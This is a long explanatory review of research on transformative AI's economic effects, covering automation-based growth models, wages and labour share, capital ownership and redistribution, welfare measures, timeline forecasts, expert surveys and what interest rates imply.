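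By this measure, US businesses had automated 33% of their tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Together with official data on output and income, these figures imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

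These results are fragile. When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate, the advantage of machines over people fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they gave no figure for the lost growth. Changing the strength of the bottlenecks moved the lost growth from 57% to 134%, and a figure above 100% means productivity would have fallen. ChatGPT's estimates of how far factories had automated in 1957 are a poor basis for numbers this sensitive. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results, and in March they still planned to repeat the exercise many times to find the margin of error.

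The measure is also limited to tasks that existed in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat computers and other inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. This keeps the model simple but makes it hard to allow for new work that people take up as machines replace them elsewhere.

### Growth of 2.5% or an explosion

The forecast adds a feedback loop. Automation makes the economy richer, which pays for more research, and the resulting ideas lead to more automation. Even with this loop, if AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 in the March 2026 draft. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 2%, compared with 19% higher in the January draft. In newer results from Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, then 2.6% and 3.0% over the coming decades.

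Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the distant future. If machines eventually do every task, income becomes infinite. This takes about two centuries, according to a summary of an earlier version of the model (Balsinde, 2026, *Past Automation and Future AI*). If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually settles at the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the third case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are almost indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so a slow start is not evidence against an eventual explosion.

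In the middle case, growth eventually levels off near 19% a year. This long-run figure is even less reliable than the forecast for 2075. Under Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, growth levels off if machines take over less than about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year, and explodes if they take over more. Their estimate of this rate, 1.7%, is far too uncertain to tell which would happen. If the true rate were half as high, the formula would put long-run growth at only about 1.3% a year.

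Their other forecast assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year. Productivity in that industry rose by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017. In the March draft, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

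In this scenario, growth would reach 10% by 2040, about five times the US average of the past century and a half. At that rate, income would double every seven years. Jones and Tonetti describe the scenario as slow because the explosion takes about 40 years from the simulation's start in 2020, but it seems slow only in comparison with forecasts of an explosion within a few years.

### Earlier low estimates

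Acemoglu (2024) and Aghion and Bunel (2024) considered only the following decade. As Jones and Tonetti report, Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of the choices behind that figure and arrived at 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1% higher under Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% higher under Aghion and Bunel's.

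Both calculations start from the share of existing tasks that AI could take over and the savings on each. They don't assume AI that replaces researchers or runs factories, which is the technology Davidson has in mind, so they don't cover the possibility of explosive growth after full automation. The two estimates differ sevenfold despite using the same approach, which shows how much the result depends on judgments about which tasks AI can do profitably.

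### How fast the last tasks go

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) uses Jones and Tonetti's January draft as an example of the gap between the two camps. He finds it a reasonable account of past automation but sees nothing in the model specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised its main parts ten years ago.

Some of his objections concern the feedback loop. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, but firms would direct research at the bottlenecks that cost them most. Because it has only one kind of idea, the model also cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. AI might also change how discovery works, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, in which case estimates from the past 40 years would no longer apply.

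The point about bottlenecks is weaker than it looks. Workers receive about two thirds of income, so firms have always had an enormous incentive to automate their work, and the historical rate of automation already reflects it. A much larger research effort would be new. The omission of self-improving AI is therefore more serious, because in the model research can grow only as fast as the economy that pays for it.

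Coey also suggests adding digital workers. Their number would rise with investment, which would relieve the shortage of human labour and remove the main limit on growth in the model. But if digital workers could do any task, adding them would assume that no weak links remained. If they could do only office work, physical tasks would still limit growth. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

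Jones and Tonetti's scenario based on computing answers part of this criticism, since it shows what their model predicts if AI breaks with past patterns. Charles Jones's broader answer is that even revolutionary technologies spread slowly. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

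In Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak traces nearly all of their disagreement to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still do some tasks, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires.

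The table shows how much this matters. It starts from Jones and Tonetti's estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023 and, for simplicity, uses a constant rate of automation.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Years until half of them are gone | Years until people do 1% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in US business since 1950 | 40 | 172 |
| 4%, as in computer manufacturing | 17 | 72 |
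| 20% | 3 | 13 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 |

The blogger's forecast corresponds roughly to the last row, where weak links would hold growth back for only a few years, however severe they were. In the first row, they would hold it back for generations.

Neither side has good evidence about the rate that matters. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 for business as a whole and in 2017 for several industries, before most of the recent progress in AI. The blogger relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and argues that the trend will carry over to physical work. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and skill at programming is weak evidence that a robot can safely lift a frail patient. The blogger also thinks robots' software can now learn well enough and that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. If that is right, more money could solve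 them quickly, but ordinary engineering problems have delayed self-driving cars for two decades.

The choice between economic models matters less than this disagreement suggests. In the newest version of Jones's fast scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30% by then. Both figures are far closer to an economic explosion than to the 2.5% that Jones's model predicts for 2075 if automation keeps its historical pace. Even the blogger expects weak links to remain once capable robots arrive, but thinks they will mostly be limits on things like energy, not on human labour.

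## What happens to wages, ownership and welfare

Growth of 30% a year would make total income soar, but most people live mainly on wages. What they gain depends on the labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital:

average pay = output × labour share ÷ number of workers

For a fixed number of workers, average pay falls only if the labour share, the fraction of output paid to workers, shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million a year and receive 60% of it, or $60,000 each. AI then raises output tenfold, to $100 million. Average pay doubles to $120,000 if the labour share falls to 12%, but halves to $30,000 if it falls to 3%.

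Pay has risen before while the labour share fell. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They estimate that its decline since 1954 accounted for about 16% of the growth in real wages, because the automation behind it raised output enough to outweigh workers' smaller share. The size of the effect is doubtful because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on whether capital is counted in dollars or thousands of dollars. They also assume competitive markets. If the labour share falls because a few firms gain the power to raise prices, wages fall too.

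### When machines can do every job

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell uses simple production formulas to show that theory alone doesn't settle whether full automation would raise or lower wages. The table applies similar formulas to an economy with 100 workers as the number of machines rises from 100 to 10,000.

| How machines and workers combine | Output | Labour share | Wage |
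|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do everything, but people still complement them a little | 30 times higher | 50% to 9% | 5.5 times higher |
| Machines replace people perfectly | 50 times higher | 50% to 1% | Unchanged |
| Same, with 5% of income going to scarce natural resources | 42 times higher | 48% to 1% | 18% lower |
| Same, with half of income going to scarce natural resources | 7 times higher | 25% to 0.5% | 86% lower |

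Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, and the economy builds enough tools for them, each person produces as much as before and wages stay the same. If their skills differ even slightly, people can specialise, and total wages rise. Both results hold under constant returns to scale, where doubling all the workers and machines exactly doubles output.

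When land or minerals are scarce, returns decrease because each robot leaves less for everyone else to work with. Increasing returns would have the opposite effect, since a larger economy allows more specialisation. Trammell thinks both forces are weak near today's conditions, because natural resources earn little and opening borders between similar countries doesn't raise output much. The table's last row shows how far wages could fall if resources came to earn much more.

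Trammell argues that a kilowatt-hour of electricity would become valuable if a robot could do a lot of human work with it. The common argument that nobody will pay a decent wage for such work therefore needs decreasing returns, or some other reason, to show that wages would fall.

The direction of technical change could supply one. Suppose some factories run on robots alone, while others employ people with tools. If robots improve faster than tools, investors move their money into the robot factories, and people have fewer tools to work with. In Trammell and Korinek's version of this model, if tools earn a third of income in the factories that employ people, each doubling of robots' productivity lowers wages by 29%. To prevent this, the technology that helps people has to improve more than half as fast as the robots. Wages can fall this way even with constant returns and some complementarity,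 which Trammell says economists often overlook.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

The transition might be harder on workers than these end states suggest. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and assume that machines take over the simplest first. Workers then move to the tasks that remain. If machines are plentiful, this raises workers' pay, because output depends on the remaining tasks and each one gets more labour. But if automation outpaces the building of machines, those tasks become so crowded that some people have to compete for work that machines can do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

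The table uses Korinek and Suh's production formula and takes the strength of bottlenecks from their simulations. A wage of 1 is what people earn after full automation.

| Tasks automated | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 19 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 31 |
| 95% | 1 | 19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

More machines delay the collapse and make the earlier rise much larger, but they don't prevent the collapse if people run out of tasks.

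Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep rising. In the second, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete. Growth eventually reaches 18% a year. In the third, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, machines rapidly take over a large share of tasks, perhaps most office work, but the rest are hard to automate. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

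Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that full automation leaves wages at a little over a third of their starting level. Trammell calls the calculation behind this figure misguided. Korinek and Suh had to decide which parts of their formula to hold fixed when extending today's economy to full automation, and another equally reasonable choice could give almost any final wage. Trammell and Korinek make the same point in their joint review, though they consider the initial rise in wages robust. So the simulations are good evidence that wages could rise and then fall, but not of how far they would fall.

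The results also change when Korinek and Suh add other features to the model. If AI automates research as well, technology improves so quickly that wages eventually soar along with output. Scarce minerals have the opposite effect. If minerals account for a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even at the slow pace of the first scenario. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects, so their results don't show which is stronger.

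### Wages tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do all valuable work but that computing power is limited. If replacing a paramedic takes computing power that could otherwise produce $80,000 of output a year, a paramedic's work is worth $80,000 a year to the economy. Wages therefore don't fall to zero, but they can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace a person. As computing power grows without limit, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

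Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live music may not be. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because the computing power is more useful elsewhere. Those jobs might be stable and pleasant, but they couldn't pay more than the cost of automating them.

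Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if the AI economy offered them less in total, they would do better to leave. Some individual workers could still lose a great deal. The argument also holds only if people and computers are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and the AI economy might outbid it for both. Restrepo accepts this, and adds that wages and income from land would still rise when taken together, which helps people who own land.

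Before computers can do everything, people with skills that computers still lack could become very well paid. If AI designed thousands of promising drugs but only experienced doctors could run the trials, companies would bid against each other for those doctors, whose pay would reflect how much output depended on them. Once AI learned to run trials too, their pay would drop to the cost of the computing that could replace them. Restrepo expects such drops to be sudden if firms have spare computing power and lack only better algorithms. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, and pay changes more smoothly.

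Partial automation may already have helped some workers in this way. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Charles Jones notes that there are now more of them and they earn more. Radiologists do many tasks besides reading scans, and those tasks, the weak links, still need people. By contrast, Jones expects Uber drivers' pay to fall because AI can take over their whole job. However, radiologists' pay might have risen anyway, for example because doctors ordered more scans.

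The number of people earning such premiums would depend on how easily others could learn the work. If displaced office workers could retrain in a year, the extra pay would soon shrink. If the last human tasks required rare abilities, then in Korinek and Suh's model a small and shrinking group of superstars would earn ever-higher incomes, while everyone else would earn no more than the cost of using a machine to do their work.

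### Who owns the machines

If most income goes to capital, living standards depend on who owns it and how governments tax it. If output per person were ten times today's level, a government could collect a tenth of output and share it equally, giving everyone an income equal to today's output per person. Without such a policy, people who owned no capital would have to live on whatever wages they could still earn.

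Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to concentrate wealth far more than in the past. If two families start with the same fortune and earn 15% a year, but one reinvests 90% of its income and the other reinvests 50%, the first will be about 15 times as rich as the second after 50 years. A family that started with nothing to invest will still have nothing. Trammell and Patel conclude that, unless the rich become unusually generous, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

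The tax would have to be global, because owners could move their capital to any country that stayed out. Getting every country to join would be very hard, since those competing for data centres would have good reason not to. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points to evidence that firms today cannot easily replace workers with machines, so returns fall as capital accumulates, which has kept capital's share of income from rising sharply. Trammell and Patel agree about the past, but think AI would remove this limit.

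A government could own part of the AI industry from the start instead of taxing wealth after it has accumulated. Hill and Menke report in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed that the largest AI companies give the US government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. That is about $2,300 per American, which Hill and Menke consider far too little, especially because the government would gradually spend the fund. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which pays for public services out of its returns.

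Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own 50% of the AI industry, a stake worth about $7 trillion (Cameron, 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). If the fund paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $800 annually. The small size of these payments is not a strong objection, because the shares would be worth far more if AI did take over most work. A better objection is that a government that owned half the industry would lose money whenever it restricted the industry, so it would have a motive not to. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want the state as a shareholder to insure themselves against regulation, competition and weak profits.

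Companies could also share their wealth voluntarily. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and more if the company grows, according to The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026). But the terms can change, and the public has no legal claim like the one a tax would give it.

Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. But unlike land, chips and power stations exist only if someone pays for them. If the public took all the returns, private investors would stop building them, and the state would have to.

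Governments could instead protect wages by reserving some work for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and calculate that slowing automation could keep wages growing indefinitely. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. At that point, automating the work and paying people an income would be much cheaper.

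National policies would do little for countries without AI companies to tax. Poorer countries have often caught up by importing machines and know-how that made their workers more productive, but Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this way of catching up. Malaysia's government is studying an AI wealth fund, but Lowyat.NET's *Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026) reports that the government has not yet explained where the money would come from.

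Any of these schemes would need political support to last. Autor and Kausik warn that countries living on mineral wealth, where labour's share of income is low, are often controlled by monarchs or oligarchs. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Trammell is more hopeful about redistribution, because governments now limit taxes partly to avoid discouraging productive people from working, and robots would work whatever the tax rate. Taxes might still discourage people from paying for the robots.

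### Whether output is the right measure

Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died of an infection in 1836, when antibiotics did not yet exist. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) use cases like this to argue that new goods matter more for welfare than larger quantities of old ones. If research mainly brings cures and longer lives, people could gain far more than output statistics suggest.

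Their slides include an example in which GDP is a misleading measure of welfare. An economy produces only food, and its productivity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, where productivity grows by only 1%. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their income on music. GDP growth is an average weighted by spending, so it falls from 5% towards 1%. Real GDP is eventually lower than it would have been without quartets, although people are better off with them. Full automation could therefore bring large benefits without explosive growth in measured GDP.

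The statistics also leave out benefits from free goods. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) uses choice experiments to estimate what goods such as Facebook and smartphone cameras are worth to people, and proposes adding those benefits to the statistics. The method covers one product at a time, so it can't easily capture the benefits of cleaner air or a longer life.

Trammell and Jones instead look at what people will pay to stay alive. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This value rises when life gets better, but also when people become so rich that an extra dollar means less to them. Interest rates help to separate the two, because they indicate how quickly an extra dollar is losing its importance. The resulting formula is:

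growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of life + rate of time preference − interest rate

The rate of time preference is how strongly people prefer benefits now to benefits later. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put the three figures at 6.0%, 1% and 4.7% a year. By these figures, welfare grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. With another way of estimating the value of life, it grew about fivefold. By the usual method, based on consumption, it only about doubled.

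These estimates are too fragile to replace GDP. They are based on an interest rate one percentage point above the rate on short-term government debt. If the right rate is four points above it, welfare has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the main estimate has welfare falling by 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe because Americans have come to live longer and gained the internet in that time.

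The formula might be even harder to apply during an economic explosion. If interest rates rose to 20%, the value of life would have to grow by more than 19% a year before the formula showed any improvement, and small errors in either number would determine the result. The formula also describes an average, and richer people pay more to avoid danger, so large gains among the owners of capital could hide losses among people who had lost their wages.

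## When it is expected, and what surveys and markets say

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A date for it can refer to when AI becomes able to do the work or to when output and wages respond, and these could be years or decades apart. Most published dates refer to what AI can do, while economists' forecasts and financial markets mainly concern the economy.

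In an influential early estimate for Open Philanthropy in 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He gave little weight to surveys because he thought researchers mostly answered them without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three young AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, but warned that they were his friends and not a representative sample.

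### Dating AI by computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced this kind of judgement with a calculation:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Cotra used several guesses from biology, such as the computing power of a human brain. Her highest, 10^45 calculations, was an estimate of everything that animal brains had computed over the course of evolution. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23.
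2. Estimate how fast developers' effective computing power grows. This depends on what they spend, what chips cost, and how much better algorithms reduce the computation needed.
3. Find the year in which developers can afford the required amount. Weighting the guesses by plausibility gives a probability for each year.

The result centred on the early 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to step 2. Cotra, and Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected effective computing power to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. If a transformative system needed a trillion times the effective computing power available in 2020, developers would reach that level in about 22 years at the slower rate and in under 12 at the faster one.

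The largest mistake was Cotra's assumption that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, when the true figure was closer to 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match an old program had halved every 16 months. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative system than on a simple benchmark. Later research found faster progress on hard tasks, because researchers had already made the obvious improvements on easy ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

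With corrected inputs, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030 instead of 2043. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the level of capability she required. She now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough, since it could soon produce AI that could automate the other sciences.

The corrected date is less reliable than it looks because it extrapolates from an investment boom. Cotra's 2022 forecast allowed for the boom to end, giving transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2040, but only 60% by 2050. If the boom had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s, spending could no longer grow as fast, and each further year would add less to its probability.

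### Forecasts in late 2026

The best-known forecast of a short timeline is "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research by 2027, which sets off an intelligence explosion. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, made its dates several years later in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and has since made them earlier again, starting with its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

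| Date of forecast | Milestone | When expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI can do all coding | 2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | A leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
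| November 2026 | Same | Probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

One method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August forecast, extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, a gain of 100%, and that this gain doubled every five months. He thought AI would be able to replace programmers altogether when it made them 20 times as fast, which would take slightly more than four doublings, until spring 2028. If AI made programmers only 4% faster, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives 2030.

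The November forecast comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both predictions assume nobody deliberately slows development. They changed their forecast mainly because METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. A speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model.

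A surprise that large is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it is also a reason to distrust the model behind it. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had failed. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. Several of the forecasters' other methods point to 2027 or 2028 too, but one of them extrapolates from what AI companies' staff say about their own productivity, and people are bad at judging how productive they are.

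OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman announced this internal goal in October 2025 and said the company might fail completely to reach it (HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as AI that can almost fully automate AI research and the scientific work that people can do remotely in most fields. That date is now very close, and people still choose most of the research problems. The companies know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

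More cautious forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress instead. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do nearly all AI research by the end of the year. By March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her predictions about software engineering already looked much too conservative. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She later thought this prediction was clearly wrong, but in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous.

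Surveys of AI researchers give later dates, which depend heavily on the question. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent expected an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of experts on how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more.

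### From ability to economic effect

Even if OpenAI met its target, the economy would not change in March 2028, because automated researchers would first have to invent something, and firms would then have to build it, get permission to sell it and learn to use it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* guesses that AI will take about ten years to spread through the economy, half as long as the personal computer took after it became useful for most jobs. It expects AI to be quicker because AI has so far spread faster than the computer did, and because AI could help organise its own adoption. On that estimate, a system that could do most jobs in 2028 would not be in general use until about 2038.

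New inventions could take even longer, especially if they need factories or clinical trials. A forecaster can therefore expect automated research within two years and unremarkable growth for the next ten without contradiction.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated these questions more carefully than earlier surveys. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected US forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and they paid participants for their time.

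Participants first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good doctoral student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI works as a collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
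- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person, but nobody had to be using it yet. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%.

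Participants then forecast annual GDP growth, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
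| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, growth hardly changes in the slow scenario, and the moderate scenario adds only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points over the first five years. No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth of 30% a year, even for the late 2040s and even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030.

Economists mostly explained this by how slowly new technology spreads, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that in the rapid scenario social unrest or a catastrophe might hold growth down, so a forecaster who predicts low growth may still expect AI to have large effects.

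Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the AI specialists' forecasts, growth of 10% or more had about a one in ten chance, and some specialists expected far more than that. Most of the disagreement among experts was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave much of the dispute about growth unresolved.

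The survey has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed it. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference, but they could not adjust for interest in AI because nobody had measured it. The survey also closed before most of the advances of 2026, though that matters less for the rapid scenario, in which participants had to assume extraordinary AI. A forecast of 3.5% growth two decades after machines outdo people at most work requires very strong bottlenecks or very slow adoption, and economists who hold it should be able to say which tasks would still need people in 2045.

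A *Financial Times* poll from October 2026 sounds more optimistic, but its question was vaguer. According to Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, 54% of the 94 economists polled in Asia, Europe and the United States expected AI to bring large economic benefits and significant productivity gains to many or nearly all G20 countries within ten years. Most did not expect a large or lasting rise in unemployment. A third said African countries with weak infrastructure were likely to fall behind.

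A "significant" gain could still be small by AI forecasters' standards. The World Bank expects world productivity growth to average about 0.8% a year this decade, down from 1.4% in the 2000s. AI could restore the old rate, which would be very welcome, but growth would still be far below 30%.

### What interest rates imply

People with money at stake might forecast more carefully than people answering a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People have less reason to save today if they expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years. If enough people expect either, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings, so the test works whether investors expect AI to bring abundance or extinction. It can even use government bonds, which have no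 direct connection with AI.

In its standard form, the theory gives:

real interest rate = rate of time preference + yearly risk of extinction + s × growth in consumption

Here s measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With s at 1, time preference at 1% and consumption growing by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected consumption to grow by 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

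Chow and his co-authors also found that countries with higher growth expectations tend to have higher long-term real interest rates. When they first made the argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. The 30-year US real rate has since risen from roughly 1.5% at the start of 2023 to roughly 2.5% in 2025. Fear or hope about AI might explain part of the rise, but so might large government deficits, tighter monetary policy and heavy borrowing to build data centres.

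Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect an explosion in growth, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss the possibility. Suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years and then has some chance of jumping to 30% for the next twenty. With no chance of a jump, the formula gives a 30-year rate of 3%. A 10% chance raises it only to about 3.4%, a 25% chance to 4% and an even chance to 5.3%. Investors value a bond mainly for the futures in which money is still scarce, so the futures in which everyone is rich have little effect on its price. A 10% chance of extinction has the same small effect on the rate as a 10% chance of a jump. Ordinary movements in interest rates could easily hide effects this small, even when the probabilities behind them would alarm most people.

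Expected growth might also fail to discourage saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of growth. More of the same goods makes an extra dollar less useful, but new goods can make it more useful. Someone who expects AI to produce a drug that adds thirty years of life has a good reason to save for it. A worker who expects AI to make their job worthless, even as the economy grows rich, also has a good reason to save.

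*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI does the work that people used to do, and the households that own the most when it arrives receive the largest share of its earnings. Households compete for that share by saving more, which would normally lower interest rates. Rates rise instead, because lenders want extra interest to make up for the lost chance to own AI. One-year rates reach between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Actual rates have stayed far below that range, so investors either do not expect such competition soon or do not expect wealth to determine who receives AI's earnings.

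### Growth so far

US growth has not visibly accelerated. GDP grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and total factor productivity by about 1.0%, according to figures that Karger and colleagues gave their participants. The computer boom of the late 1990s may have added 0.65 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The economists in the survey expect AI to add about half as much by 2030.

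AI could raise GDP growth before it makes anyone more productive, because building data centres counts as output. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that 78% of chief economists polled by the World Economic Forum expected data-centre investment to contribute significantly to global growth. In the first half of 2025, US investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for most GDP growth, before subtracting imported chips and servers. National accounts do not separate AI servers from other computers, so the exact share due to AI is unknown.

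AI investment also adds to growth only while it is rising as a share of output. If it rose from 1% of output to 2% in one year, it would add about one percentage point to growth that year, and nothing the next year if it stayed at 2%. Total factor productivity is a better sign of the acceleration that forecasters describe, because extra investment does not raise it by itself. Confirming an acceleration would still take more than a few years, since faster productivity growth over that period could also come from an ordinary recovery.

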